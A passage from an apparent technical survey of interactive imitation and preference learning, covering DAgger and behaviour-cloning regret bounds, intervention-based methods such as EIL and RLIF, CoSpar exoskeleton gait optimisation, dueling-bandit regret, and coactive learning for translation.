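Step 4 is an online learning method known as follow-the-leader, which always picks the option with the lowest total loss so far. Here the options are policies. The loss ℓ_t(π) is the average disagreement between a policy π and the person's labels, over the states that the robot reached in round t with its policy π_t. Let ε now be the average loss, over all T rounds, of the best single policy in hindsight, and let g be the learner's average regret. By the definition of regret,

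(1/T) Σ_t ℓ_t(π_t) = ε + g

If the losses are strongly convex, g shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. The left side is an average of T numbers, and each number is one policy's disagreement with the person on the states that policy reached itself. At least one of the T policies therefore disagrees with the person by no more than ε + g when it is driving, which behaviour cloning cannot ensure.

The second half of the proof turns disagreement into cost. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person drives perfectly normally from the next step on. Ross and colleagues start with a run in which the person drives all H steps, then let the robot drive the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each change adds at most u times the probability of a disagreement at that step. After all H changes, the robot is driving the whole run. Once T is large enough for g to add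 only a constant, the result is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεH + a constant

where J is the expected total cost of a run and π* is the person's own policy. The table leaves out the constant and uses ε = 0.01 and H = 100 again.

| Effect of one wrong action | u | uεH | εH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person could recover in one step | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The person would need five steps | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Nobody could recover | 100 | 100 | 100 |

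The comparison makes DAgger look a little better than it should, because the error rate ε applies to the person's states in εH² but to the robot's states in uεH. The robot's states include more strange situations and are probably harder to get right.

The bound also assumes that the robot knows its exact loss in every round. When the loss is estimated from a limited number of runs, Ross and colleagues' analysis requires on the order of u²H² ln(1/δ) runs for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For u = 1, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, that is about 30,000 runs, ignoring constant factors. They expected that a finer analysis could replace H² with roughly H.

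### Regret against the labels

DAgger's regret measures agreement with the person's labels. The algorithm doesn't use the person's hidden cost, and two robots with the same label loss can have very different costs. Suppose two cars each make one wrong choice in 100 steps. The first brakes late and recovers immediately. The second drives into a ditch on its first step and stays there. At every later step the person's label is "stay put", and the car does so. Both cars have a label loss of 0.01, but the first has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 100. The bound holds for both only because u is 1 for the first car and 100 for the second.

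The bound also includes the person's own mistakes. If the person's driving has a loss 10 higher per run than the best possible driving, the bound on the robot's regret against the best driving includes that 10 however long the robot trains. The preference perceptron's bound has no such term if the corrections are α-informative without slack.

The most important difference from the earlier bounds is that the learner's own policy affects the losses it faces. The best policy in hindsight is the one that best matches the labels in the states the learner reached. If the learner kept ending up in ditches, a policy that would never have entered one is still scored on how well it matches the labels there. Low regret therefore does not mean that the learner drives as well as the best policy in hindsight would have driven by itself.

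Ross and colleagues therefore assume that, for any distribution of states, some available policy has a small loss. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists achievable loss at visited states among the conditions behind DAgger's improved bounds. The condition can fail if the person knows something the robot cannot observe. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a driver who understands hand gestures at a junction when the car cannot recognise them. No policy can then match the labels, so ε stays high even if the regret falls to zero.

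In the racing game, learning to match the human player's labels led to good driving. The player labelled about 1,000 images per lap with the right joystick position. DAgger's car almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. An earlier method, which picks at random among policies from different rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Training did not use the number of falls, so this is a fair test of the link between matching labels and driving well, though on one track only.

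Ross and colleagues also used a planning program as the expert in the game Super Mario Bros. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's player got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner labeled those positions and the player learned to escape.

### When recordings are enough

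For more than a decade, the contrast between εH² and uεH was the standard argument for interactive teaching. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that much of the gap came from the analysis. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which many systems already used. This loss is large when the policy gave a low probability to the action the person took.

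Their proof looks at whole runs instead of single steps. The robot's run and the person's run are identical until the first disagreement. The probability that a run contains any disagreement is therefore the same whether the robot or the person is driving, and the change of states stops mattering. Suppose the total cost of a run lies between 0 and R, the person always does the same thing in the same state, and the robot chooses among |Π| candidate policies that include the person's. After n recorded runs, the robot's expected cost exceeds the person's by at most

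8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, R = H = 100 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 recordings keep the excess below 10. If the runs become ten times as long, the robot needs ten times as many recordings for the same guarantee. The older analysis allowed for a hundred times as many.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can beat the order H/n on every problem, even if it can question the person during the robot's runs. The problem they use in the proof has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, with u = 1. Interaction therefore has no worst-case advantage under these assumptions. The older bound of εH² still holds for a policy with error rate ε, but the new result shows that cloning can reach a low enough ε with fewer recordings than researchers had thought.

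DAgger keeps its advantage if the robot learns a separate rule for every step of the run. Practical systems rarely do this, but they break other assumptions of the theorem. Foster and colleagues suggest that the benefits people see from interaction probably arise when those assumptions fail. Later papers have examined several of these cases.

A robot arm never matches the person exactly, because its actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this. For example, an error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

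The robot's model may also be too simple to represent what the person does. Suppose somebody walks round a chair on the left or the right depending on their mood. Copying them requires a model of the mood, but a robot can do the job just as well if it knows that both sides are equally good. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a robot that can question the person needs only to represent the value of each action under the person's policy. Without interaction, a robot that can represent only these values needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the person's policy.

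In simulations, the OVI algorithm did better than both cloning and DAgger, especially when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's. It used ten rounds of questions, far fewer than the proof requires. The number of questions in the proof grows with H⁵, which is ten billion for H = 100.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers an expert whose answers are noisy. Its algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight for every candidate policy. For each run, it picks a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight, queries the expert about that run, and then raises the weights of the policies that assigned high probability to the expert's answers. The paper proves a regret bound for NAIL and recommends interactive training in practice.

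### What labels cost the person

The result of Foster and colleagues counts whole runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labels instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, asks for one label per run, in a randomly chosen state, and updates the policy immediately. With N labels, its excess cost is at most

uH [ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ)] / N

Suppose giving a label on request takes the person C times as much effort as one recorded step of ordinary driving. STAGGER then has the better guarantee if C is well below R/u, which is 20 when R = 100 and u = 5. In four simulated movement tasks with trained programs as experts, STAGGER often did at least as well as cloning while using half as many labels, although it gained less on the easier tasks.

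C may be high for people. In 2017, Laskey and colleagues compared robot-centred teaching, in which a person labels the robot's states, with human-centred teaching, in which the person demonstrates. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, draws two objections to labelling from that comparison. The person has to label states that a good driver would never reach, and doing so can be mentally demanding and unsafe. The paper also cites experience with a flying robot, where people had to give labels without controlling the machine. They responded late and overcorrected because they could not feel the effect of their actions.

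*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes how constant switching makes the system oscillate when the person and the robot share control from moment to moment, which makes good corrections hard to give.

The person watches the robot, takes full control when it gets into trouble, and hands control back when the trouble is over. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) adds only the steps from these takeovers to the training data. Li and Zhang suggest that a short takeover could take the person less effort than labelling each of its states separately, but they leave modelling this effort to future work.

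Takeovers weaken DAgger's guarantee, because its proof needs labels for the states that the robot reaches by itself, and during a takeover the person chooses the states. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, write that the regret bound remains essentially the same. However, Spencer and colleagues' analysis of HG-DAgger bounds only how well the robot copies the recoveries, and they note that the robot may be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them. For example, a car may learn to swerve away from a wall without learning to stay in the middle of the corridor. The no-regret argument still applies to takeovers, but it bounds the loss on a different set of states, so Spencer and colleagues are right to treat the result as weaker.

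### Learning from when the person steps in

Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) also learns from the periods when the person does not intervene. They assume that the person considers some state-action pairs good enough, lets the robot act while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves to steer it back.

The robot keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the cost of action a in state s and always takes the action with the lowest estimate. Each part of a run gives it a constraint involving a fixed threshold B.

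| Part of the run | What the robot infers | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The person lets the robot drive | The robot's action is good enough | Q(s,a) ≤ B |
| The last steps before a takeover | The robot's action is not good enough | Q(s,a) > B |
| The takeover | The person's action a is better than any other action a′ | Q(s,a) < Q(s,a′) |

HG-DAgger uses only the third constraint. The first two come from the timing of the intervention alone, so a robot could learn them from someone who only presses an emergency stop.

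To train the estimate, Spencer and colleagues give each constraint a convex loss:

- max(0, Q(s,a) − B) for an action that was good enough
- max(0, B − Q(s,a)) for an action that was not
- Σ max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)), summed over the other actions, for an action in a takeover

Suppose B is 0. The robot drove without intervention at an estimate of −0.4, then reached a state where the estimate was −0.1, and the person took over. The first loss is 0. The second is 0.1, because the estimate should have been above the threshold when the person took over. The person then steered left. The robot's estimates were 0.3 for steering left, 0.1 for going straight, and 0.5 for steering right. The third loss is 0.2, because going straight had a better estimate than the person's choice.

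After every round, the robot adds the new constraints to the old ones and minimises the total loss. This is follow-the-leader again, and by DAgger's averaging argument, at least one of the T estimates has a loss of at most ε + g on the states the robot reaches using that estimate.

A low value of this loss does not guarantee good driving, however. If B is 0 and the robot sets all its weights to zero, every estimate is 0 and all three losses are 0, the lowest possible value. All actions then tie, so the robot may do anything. Adding a margin fixes this, for example by replacing the first loss with max(0, 1 + Q(s,a) − B) and changing the other two in the same way. Each broken constraint would then add at least 1 to the loss, so a low loss would mean few broken constraints. Schmittle and colleagues' hinge loss has such a margin. Spencer and colleagues' car did learn to drive, so its training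 evidently did not end at zero weights.

Even with a margin, the guarantee stops at good enough, as it did with silence below a threshold.

### A small car at a sharp corner

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on MuSHR, the small racecar that Schmittle and colleagues simulated, with the same choice of 64 short paths. A program with fixed weights first acted as the expert in simulation. In these tests, EIL needed fewer steps than cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger to reach a given quality of driving, both in total and when counting only the steps that needed the expert.

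One human expert then taught the real car to take a sharp right turn. The table shows how many steps passed before the car consistently avoided collisions and how jerky its steering was at the end of training.

| Method | Steps by the person | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
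| The person's own driving | – | – | 0.0114 |

Cloning failed to learn the turn in all 24 runs. Both takeover methods succeeded with a few hundred steps of human driving, which for EIL was about a minute. Spencer and colleagues write that the real-car results confirmed the simulation's finding about sample efficiency, but HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with half as many total steps as EIL. EIL's advantage was that it drove more steadily. HG-DAgger had trained mostly on sudden recoveries and weaved down the corridor, while EIL had also learned from the long stretches when the person was content to leave the car alone.

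These results come from one driver at one corner, with one figure per method, so chance may explain some of the differences. The study also did not measure regret.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

A person can often spot a mistake without being able to fix it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver will learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to stay out of such situations.

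RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a person takes over and 0 for every other step. The robot then uses reinforcement learning to maximise its total reward, so it tries to avoid takeovers. It can learn from the person's actions during a takeover, but it doesn't have to copy them.

Everything now depends on when the person steps in. Luo and colleagues assume that the person judges the robot by a reference policy, which may be better than what the person can do with their own hands. The person usually takes over if, by this standard, their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a threshold τ. Let V* be the value of the best policy, V_ref that of the reference policy and V_exp that of the person's own control. The value of a policy is its expected total reward in the real task, with each later step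 counting γ times as much as the one before. Luo and colleagues bound the final robot's shortfall by

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + τε/(1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from the person's or the reference policy's. For DAgger they get the same expression with V* − V_exp in place of the minimum. If V* is 90, V_ref is 85, V_exp is 60 and the last term is 5, the bound is 10 for RLIF and 35 for DAgger.

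The minimum seems to need a stricter rule for takeovers than the paper's. Suppose the best action is worth 1 per step, and the person knows of one worth 0.9 but can only carry out one worth 0.3. A robot that copies the person's action does as well as the person, so under the rule as written the person never takes over. The robot then falls 0.7 per step short of the best action, although with τ = 0.05 the bound allows at most 0.15. The bound would make sense if the person compared the robot with the action worth 0.9 and took over whenever the robot fell more than τ short of that.

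The simulations were more encouraging than this example. In one task, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position. The table shows the average scores of robots trained by simulated experts of different skill levels.

| Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers by the value rule | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

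With the least skilled expert, RLIF scored about six times as high as that expert. But the comparison with HG-DAgger is uneven, because RLIF's simulated expert used the reference policy's values to decide when to step in, while HG-DAgger's stepped in when the robot's action differed too much from its own. Some of RLIF's advantage may therefore come from better-timed interventions. Luo and colleagues found that RLIF did worse when they made the reference values less accurate.

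A human operator then trained a real seven-jointed arm, using a 3D mouse to take over. In one task, the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, using only camera images. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including computation and resetting the robot. In a second task, the arm had to unfold a cloth, and it succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

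These success rates show that a robot can improve quickly from takeovers. They do not test a regret bound, because they leave out failures during training and there is no known best policy to compare with. The theorem covers only the robot's policy after the robot has learned to avoid takeovers as well as possible.

### Late, early and missed takeovers

EIL requires an assumption about which of the robot's steps caused a takeover. On the MuSHR car, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, or about 3 metres of driving, as bad. They chose 15 because the car plans that many steps ahead, which is usually much longer than a person's reaction time.

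Suppose the car starts to go wrong at step 30.

- If the person takes over at step 50, the robot marks steps 35 to 49 as bad. It treats steps 30 to 34 as good enough, although the car was already in trouble.
- If a nervous person takes over at step 30, before the car has done anything wrong, the robot marks steps 15 to 29 as bad.
- If the person misses the problem and the car recovers by luck, the robot treats the whole run as good enough.

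RLIF penalises only one step and uses reinforcement learning to find which earlier steps tend to lead to it. This makes it less dependent on a fixed window, but a missed takeover is just as misleading, because a dangerous step that the person fails to notice gets a reward of 0, the same as a perfect one.

In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied the expert's threshold for stepping in and measured the car's driving after 200 steps. An expert who stepped in too readily did much more of the driving and kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from. An expert who was too passive gave the car almost nothing to learn from. The best results came from a threshold in between.

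*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* notes that methods based on takeovers tend to do well in practice, but that a long takeover may carry the robot far from the states it would reach by itself. The person then has to keep the corrections relevant. *Physical AI* describes a system called Sirius that tries to judge their relevance from the record of past takeovers. It estimates how much to trust each sample and weights the training data accordingly.

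Real people, like those in Wang's data, are unlikely to follow a fixed rule. Spencer and colleagues told their only driver to take over as consistently as possible, and left the effects of less consistent people for a later study.

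## Exoskeleton gaits chosen by comparison

A takeover helps only if the person can do the task better than the robot. Someone walking in a powered exoskeleton can hardly demonstrate a better gait, because the machine moves their legs, but they can tell which of two gaits felt better. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) designed the CoSpar algorithm to learn from such comparisons in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*.

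Their exoskeleton, Atalante, has 12 powered joints and is designed for people with impaired leg mobility. The researchers computed a library of stable gaits in advance, so CoSpar only had to find the most comfortable one. They also measured how much energy people used, but could not infer comfort from it because the exoskeleton does the work of walking.

### How CoSpar chooses a gait

CoSpar assumes that every gait x has a hidden utility f(x), which need not be linear in the gait's features. If comfort were linear in step length, the best step would always be the shortest or the longest available. CoSpar starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, under which similar gaits tend to have similar utilities. An answer about 12 cm steps therefore also helps it estimate the utility of 13 cm steps.

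The model allows for unreliable answers. The person judges each gait with a random error of standard deviation σ and picks the one that seems better, so they prefer x to x′ with probability

Φ([f(x) − f(x′)] / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities differ by σ, the person picks the better gait 76% of the time. If they differ by 2σ, it is 92%.

Each trial has five steps.

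1. CoSpar draws a utility function at random, with more plausible functions more likely to come up.
2. The exoskeleton walks with the gait that this function rates highest.
3. The person says whether it was better or worse than the previous gait, or that they have no preference.
4. The person may suggest a change, such as a longer step.
5. CoSpar updates the probabilities of the utility functions.

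Step 1 is Thompson sampling, an old method for balancing exploration with using what the learner already knows. Early on, the drawn functions differ a lot, and so do the gaits. As answers accumulate, the functions become more similar and the exoskeleton repeats the same few gaits.

Comparing each gait with the previous one gives 19 comparisons from 20 trials, while testing gaits in separate pairs gives only 10. In simulations with 100 artificial utility functions, separate pairs led to the slowest learning.

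A suggestion is coactive feedback, and CoSpar stores it as a comparison in which the person prefers the suggested gait to the one just walked. The person hasn't tried the suggested gait, so the designer can give this comparison less weight. "Longer" adds 2 cm and "slightly longer" adds 1 cm, so a suggestion can overshoot when the gait is nearly right, as a push on a robot arm can. Suggestions always helped in the simulations, but the simulated person based them on the true utility.

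### Trials with nine people

Three able-bodied people walked 20 trials each, with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. CoSpar had narrowed its search to a fairly small range after five trials. After the twentieth, each person tried the step lengths with the highest, average and lowest utility under the model, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance one time in 216. One of the three also tested step length together with duration, and then with width, and the blind rankings again agreed with the model.

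The number of possible gaits multiplies with each added parameter. Ten values for each of six parameters make a million gaits, and CoSpar would need a matrix with a trillion entries to relate every pair. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem with LineCoSpar. In each trial, LineCoSpar considers only the gaits along a random line through the gait it currently estimates to be best, plus any gaits it already has feedback about.

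Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton walked 30 trials each. They then compared the gait the model rated highest with four random gaits, without knowing that the learning phase had ended. The top-rated gait won all four comparisons for four people, three for the fifth and one for the sixth. It won 20 of the 24 comparisons in total, and choosing at random would produce at least that many wins less than once in a thousand attempts.

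Beating random gaits is an easy test, though. A gait better than 80% of the alternatives would win all four comparisons 41% of the time. Tucker and colleagues also found that the algorithm chose gaits more often in the regions it rated highly, but it is designed to do that, so the finding is weak evidence that the ratings were right. Neither study measured regret, because nobody knew any participant's best gait.

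The learned gaits varied widely. The tallest volunteer, at 1.85 m, ended up with steps of about 8 cm, while one who was 1.66 m tall ended up with steps of about 18 cm. When the researchers predicted each person's choices using a walking cost fitted to the other five people's choices, the predictions were right between 62.5% and 100% of the time for five people and 12.5% of the time for the sixth. People with paraplegia, whom the exoskeleton is meant to help, may differ from these volunteers too.

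### The cost of offering two options

A correction can introduce an option that the system hasn't considered. In a dueling bandit, the system picks both options that the person compares, so if it never offers 12 cm steps, the person's answers won't reveal a preference for that length. The system therefore has to explore, and its regret counts both options in each comparison.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives two common definitions of regret. Average regret is the utility of the best option minus the mean utility of the two offered. Weak regret subtracts the utility of the better offered option instead. On the mug desk, where the front corner is best, the two definitions give the following values.

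| Spots offered | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the laptop, back corner | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Beside the laptop, front corner | 0.4 | 0 |
| Front corner, back corner | 0.1 | 0 |
| Front corner twice | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row has zero average regret, but the user's answer there gives no information because the two options are the same. CoSpar partly avoids this problem by accepting suggestions, since a user can suggest a gait that CoSpar hasn't offered.

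Yue, Broder and colleagues proved the classical regret bound for K options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. They measure regret in probabilities, so they don't need to know anyone's utilities. Here, ε(b,b′) is the probability that b beats b′, minus 1/2. If b* is the best option, the strong regret of offering b and b′ is ε(b*,b) + ε(b*,b′).

The bound rests on three assumptions about the person, whose probabilities must also stay fixed.

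- **Total order:** the options have a ranking, and a higher one always beats a lower one more than half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** a wider gap in the ranking never makes the preference weaker. If short steps beat medium ones 70% of the time and medium beat long 60%, short must beat long at least 70% of the time.
- **Stochastic triangle inequality:** the advantages over 50% add up to at least the advantage across the whole gap. In the same example, short can beat long at most 80% of the time.

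The Interleaved Filter algorithm compares one candidate with all the other options in turn. It drops an option once the results show, at a set confidence level, that the candidate is better. If they instead show that the option is better, that option becomes the new candidate, and the algorithm also drops every option that was trailing the old one. When a single option remains, the algorithm pairs it with itself in every later round.

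Telling two options apart takes about ln(TK)/ε² comparisons, and each costs about ε, so a match between them costs about ln(TK)/ε. The improved version of the algorithm plays a number of matches proportional to K, on average. With ε now standing for the gap between the best two options, the expected regret is

O((K/ε) ln T)

Yue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat this bound by more than a constant factor. The bound applies to both strong and weak regret.

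### Three gaits with no best one

Suppose a person compares two gaits on three qualities and chooses the one that is better on more of them. The table scores each gait from 1 to 3 on each quality.

| Gait | Smoothness | Speed | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short steps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium steps | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Long steps | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The short gait beats the medium one on smoothness and balance, the medium gait beats the long one on smoothness and speed, and the long gait beats the short one on speed and balance. If the person prefers the gait that is better on two of the three criteria but sometimes makes a mistake, they might choose it 70% of the time in each pair. No set of utilities reproduces these choices, because the short gait would need a higher utility than the medium one, the medium a higher utility than the long, and the long a higher utility than the short.

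There is no b*, so the strong regret above is undefined. Interleaved Filter still returns a gait, but which one depends on the gait it starts with. If it starts with short, it will usually end up with long, which beats short, although the person would prefer medium to long 70% of the time. CoSpar would treat the cycle as noise and, given equal evidence on every pair, rate the three gaits about equally.

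A designer can choose another standard, such as the average share of comparisons that a gait wins. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) notes that its methods extend to this standard, called Borda regret. Suppose short beats medium 90% of the time, medium beats long 60%, and long beats short 60%. Short then has the highest average, 65%, although long usually beats it.

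Regret guarantees can still hold under less extreme inconsistencies. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) point out that the early algorithms need a total order, but *Beat the Mean Bandit* allows violations of strong transitivity. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) extended the K ln T rate to a much wider class of problems. Their algorithm needs only a Condorcet winner, a gait that beats every other gait, so preferences among the rest may form a cycle.

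### Comparing whole sequences

A person may also compare two whole runs of a robot, each made up of many actions. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) extends the method behind CoSpar to this problem. *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Novoseller, 2020) presents the two lines of work together.

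A person's preference between two runs doesn't show which actions led to it. Novoseller and colleagues assume that the utility of a run is the sum of a hidden reward for each action in each state. Their algorithm keeps probabilities for these rewards and for how actions change the state. In every round, it uses these probabilities to draw two models of the rewards and state changes, works out the best policy for each, and carries out both. It then fits the rewards to the person's answers by linear regression, using the difference in how often the two runs took each action in each state. The robot incurs regret for both runs but learns only from the difference between them, so the researchers could not reuse the standard analysis of linear bandits.

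For S states, A actions and T steps, the regret grows at a rate of

S√(2AT ln A)

This was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning that they knew of. It assumes that the probability of preferring one run over another rises linearly with the difference in their utilities. The guarantee is Bayesian, meaning that it bounds the regret averaged over the problems the algorithm considers possible at the start, and it holds with a chosen probability 1 − δ.

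The rate is asymptotic, so it describes the regret as T tends to infinity but doesn't bound it after any particular number of rounds. This is because the proof shows only that the model of how actions change the state eventually becomes accurate. Self-Sparring, the algorithm that CoSpar extends, also has an asymptotic guarantee, but only for a version that treats every option separately. That guarantee doesn't cover CoSpar, because CoSpar relates similar gaits to each other.

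Saha, Pacchiano and Lee proved a finite-time bound in *Dueling RL* (2021). Describe each policy by d features whose size is at most B, and let T now be the number of comparisons. The main term is

2γ_T √(2Td ln(1 + TB/d))

where γ_T expresses how far the estimated weights could still be from the true ones. Further terms cover errors in the robot's model of how actions change the state. The proof limits each round's regret by the remaining uncertainty about the difference between the two policies. Each comparison reduces this uncertainty, so the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

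Recent papers change the feedback or the goal. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025), the person compares two actions in each state instead of two runs, so the algorithm doesn't have to work out which action in a run mattered. The preferences may also come from an opponent. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* allows the hidden utility to come from a general class of functions. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) requires that an algorithm be likely to choose the same sequence of comparisons if someone repeats the experiment. A clinic might want this from an exoskeleton, so that a patient's second fitting doesn't produce a different gait because of a few chance answers.

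### Wrong answers and changing wishes

The models above account for random slips. Corrupted answers are worse because they depart from the person's usual probabilities, and may do so in the same direction every time.

Let C be the total amount of corruption and d the number of features. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) proves that no algorithm can avoid regret of order dC in the worst case, in addition to the d√T/40 that is unavoidable even without corruption. In the proof, an adversary corrupts the first C comparisons that involve one particular option. The learner doesn't know which option this is, so it has to try about d options more than C times each. Ignoring constants, five corrupted comparisons with six features could add 30 to the regret.

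*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives an upper bound on regret for problems with a Condorcet winner. Average regret still tends to zero if C grows more slowly than T, but the bound grows with the square of the number of options.

That condition can fail in an exoskeleton. Suppose a new user feels safer with every trial and therefore tends to prefer the current gait to the previous one, whatever the gaits are. The corruption then grows in proportion to T, so more trials don't help. Putting the gaits in random order, as in the blind rankings, reduces this bias in the final check but not in the learning before it.

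*Dueling bandit gradient descent*, an older method, offers its current choice and a nearby variation for comparison. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) studies this method when some answers are corrupted, and sets the distance between the two options in proportion to 1/T^a, where T is the number of rounds and a is at most 1/4. Options that are further apart should be easier to distinguish despite wrong answers, but exploring them adds more regret. Even without corruption, there are problems on which the regret is at least of order T^(1−a). For 10,000 rounds, T^(1−a) is 1,000 with a = 1/4 and about 4,000 with a = 0.1. The paper's guarantee under corruption holds only for sufficiently large T.

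If the person's preferences change, regret against a fixed standard can understate how poorly a system does. *ANACONDA* (2022) gives an example in which one option is best for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half. A system that always offers the first option has hardly any regret against a fixed standard, but its dynamic regret grows in proportion to T. Interleaved Filter could have the same problem, because once it compares a gait only with itself, it can't detect that the person has begun to prefer another.

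Saha and Gupta prove bounds on dynamic regret for both sudden and gradual changes, and show that these are the best possible rates.

| Change in preferences | Order of dynamic regret | K = 15, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| M sudden switches | √(MKT) | 775 for M = 4 |
| Gradual drift of total size V | V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 1,145 for V = 1 |

The last column ignores constants and logarithms. Quadrupling the number of switches only doubles the first bound. Tucker and colleagues name changing preferences as a problem for future work on exoskeletons. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes one approach, in which each question follows from the person's previous choice.

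### What thirty trials can establish

Only bounds that hold at a finite number of rounds are informative about a single session. The exoskeleton's 15 step lengths provide a test of these bounds.

| Bound | Order of total regret | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | (K/ε) ln T | Every T of at least K |
| Saha and Gupta, fixed standard | √(KT) | Finite T |
| *Dueling RL* | √(Td ln T), plus errors about state changes | Finite T |
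| Novoseller and colleagues | S√(2AT ln A) | T tending to infinity |

Suppose the best step length beats the next best 60% of the time, so ε = 0.1. After 20 comparisons, the first bound is about 450 even without its constant, yet the regret cannot exceed 20. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 1,040 comparisons, which would take nearly 30 hours at the pace of the LineCoSpar trials. Interleaved Filter could not discard any step length in a 20-trial session, because its confidence rule requires at least 34 comparisons between two gaits, even if one wins every time.

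The second bound looks slightly better, at about 17 out of a possible 20, but its constant could easily cancel that advantage. With a million gaits, it would need more than a million comparisons. Even if the asymptotic rate of Novoseller and colleagues held from the start, a small problem with six states, two actions and runs of ten steps would need about 2,000 comparisons.

This is partly because comparisons carry little information. A yes-or-no answer that is right 70% of the time carries at most 0.12 bits, so 29 such answers give at most 3.4 bits, but picking out one of 15 step lengths takes 3.9 bits. If the answers were right 95% of the time, they would give about 21 bits, just enough to pick out one gait in a million. But nearly equal gaits are hard to tell apart, so answers get less reliable as the search closes in on the best one.

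The preference perceptron's bound becomes informative sooner, after 20 corrections if there is no slack and α is above 0.22. But it requires features in which comfort is linear, and CoSpar uses a different algorithm.

CoSpar's good results in so few trials probably come more from its assumption that similar gaits feel similar, which the classical bound for K separate options doesn't use. Suggestions also help. When step length is the only parameter, a person can ask for a longer, slightly longer, slightly shorter or shorter step, or for no change, and a choice among these five answers can carry up to 2.3 bits. Bıyık describes other ways to learn more from each trial, such as asking how strongly the person prefers a gait, combining comparisons with ratings, and choosing the questions expected to be most informative. His group has combined ratings and comparisons to learn which exoskeleton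 gaits people prefer.

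## Edits and comments on a language model's text

Coactive learning assumes the kind of feedback that translators give when they edit a machine's sentence. They write a new sentence, and most stop when it is good enough for their purpose. Someone comparing two exoskeleton gaits, by contrast, can only choose between the gaits offered.

### Corrected translations

*Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen, 2015) adapts the preference perceptron to phrase-based translation, the usual method before neural networks. A phrase-based system splits a sentence into phrases, translates each one and arranges the results. It can often reach the same translation in several ways. For "voiture rouge", it may translate both words as one phrase, or translate them separately and swap them. Both routes give "red car", but their features differ because they include phrase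 probabilities and reordering. The person who corrects the translation never sees the route, which translation researchers call a derivation.

The system presents the sentence y_t that its highest-scoring derivation h_t produces. When it receives the corrected sentence ȳ_t, it finds the derivation h̄_t of that sentence that it scores highest, and updates its weights:

w_{t+1} = w_t + s_t [φ(x_t, ȳ_t, h̄_t) − φ(x_t, y_t, h_t)]

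The factor s_t is the distance between the two feature vectors, so big corrections count for more. With D_T as the sum of the squares of s_t, the bound is

Reg_T / T ≤ 2R‖w*‖√D_T / (αT) + (1/(αT)) Σ_t ξ_t

If every s_t is 1, then D_T = T and the bound is the original one for search rankings. Sokolov and colleagues point out that their bound is better whenever D_T is below T, but the two bounds are not directly comparable, because their α-informative condition also multiplies the person's improvement by s_t. Halving every s_t halves both √D_T and the α that the same corrections satisfy, so the bound does not change.

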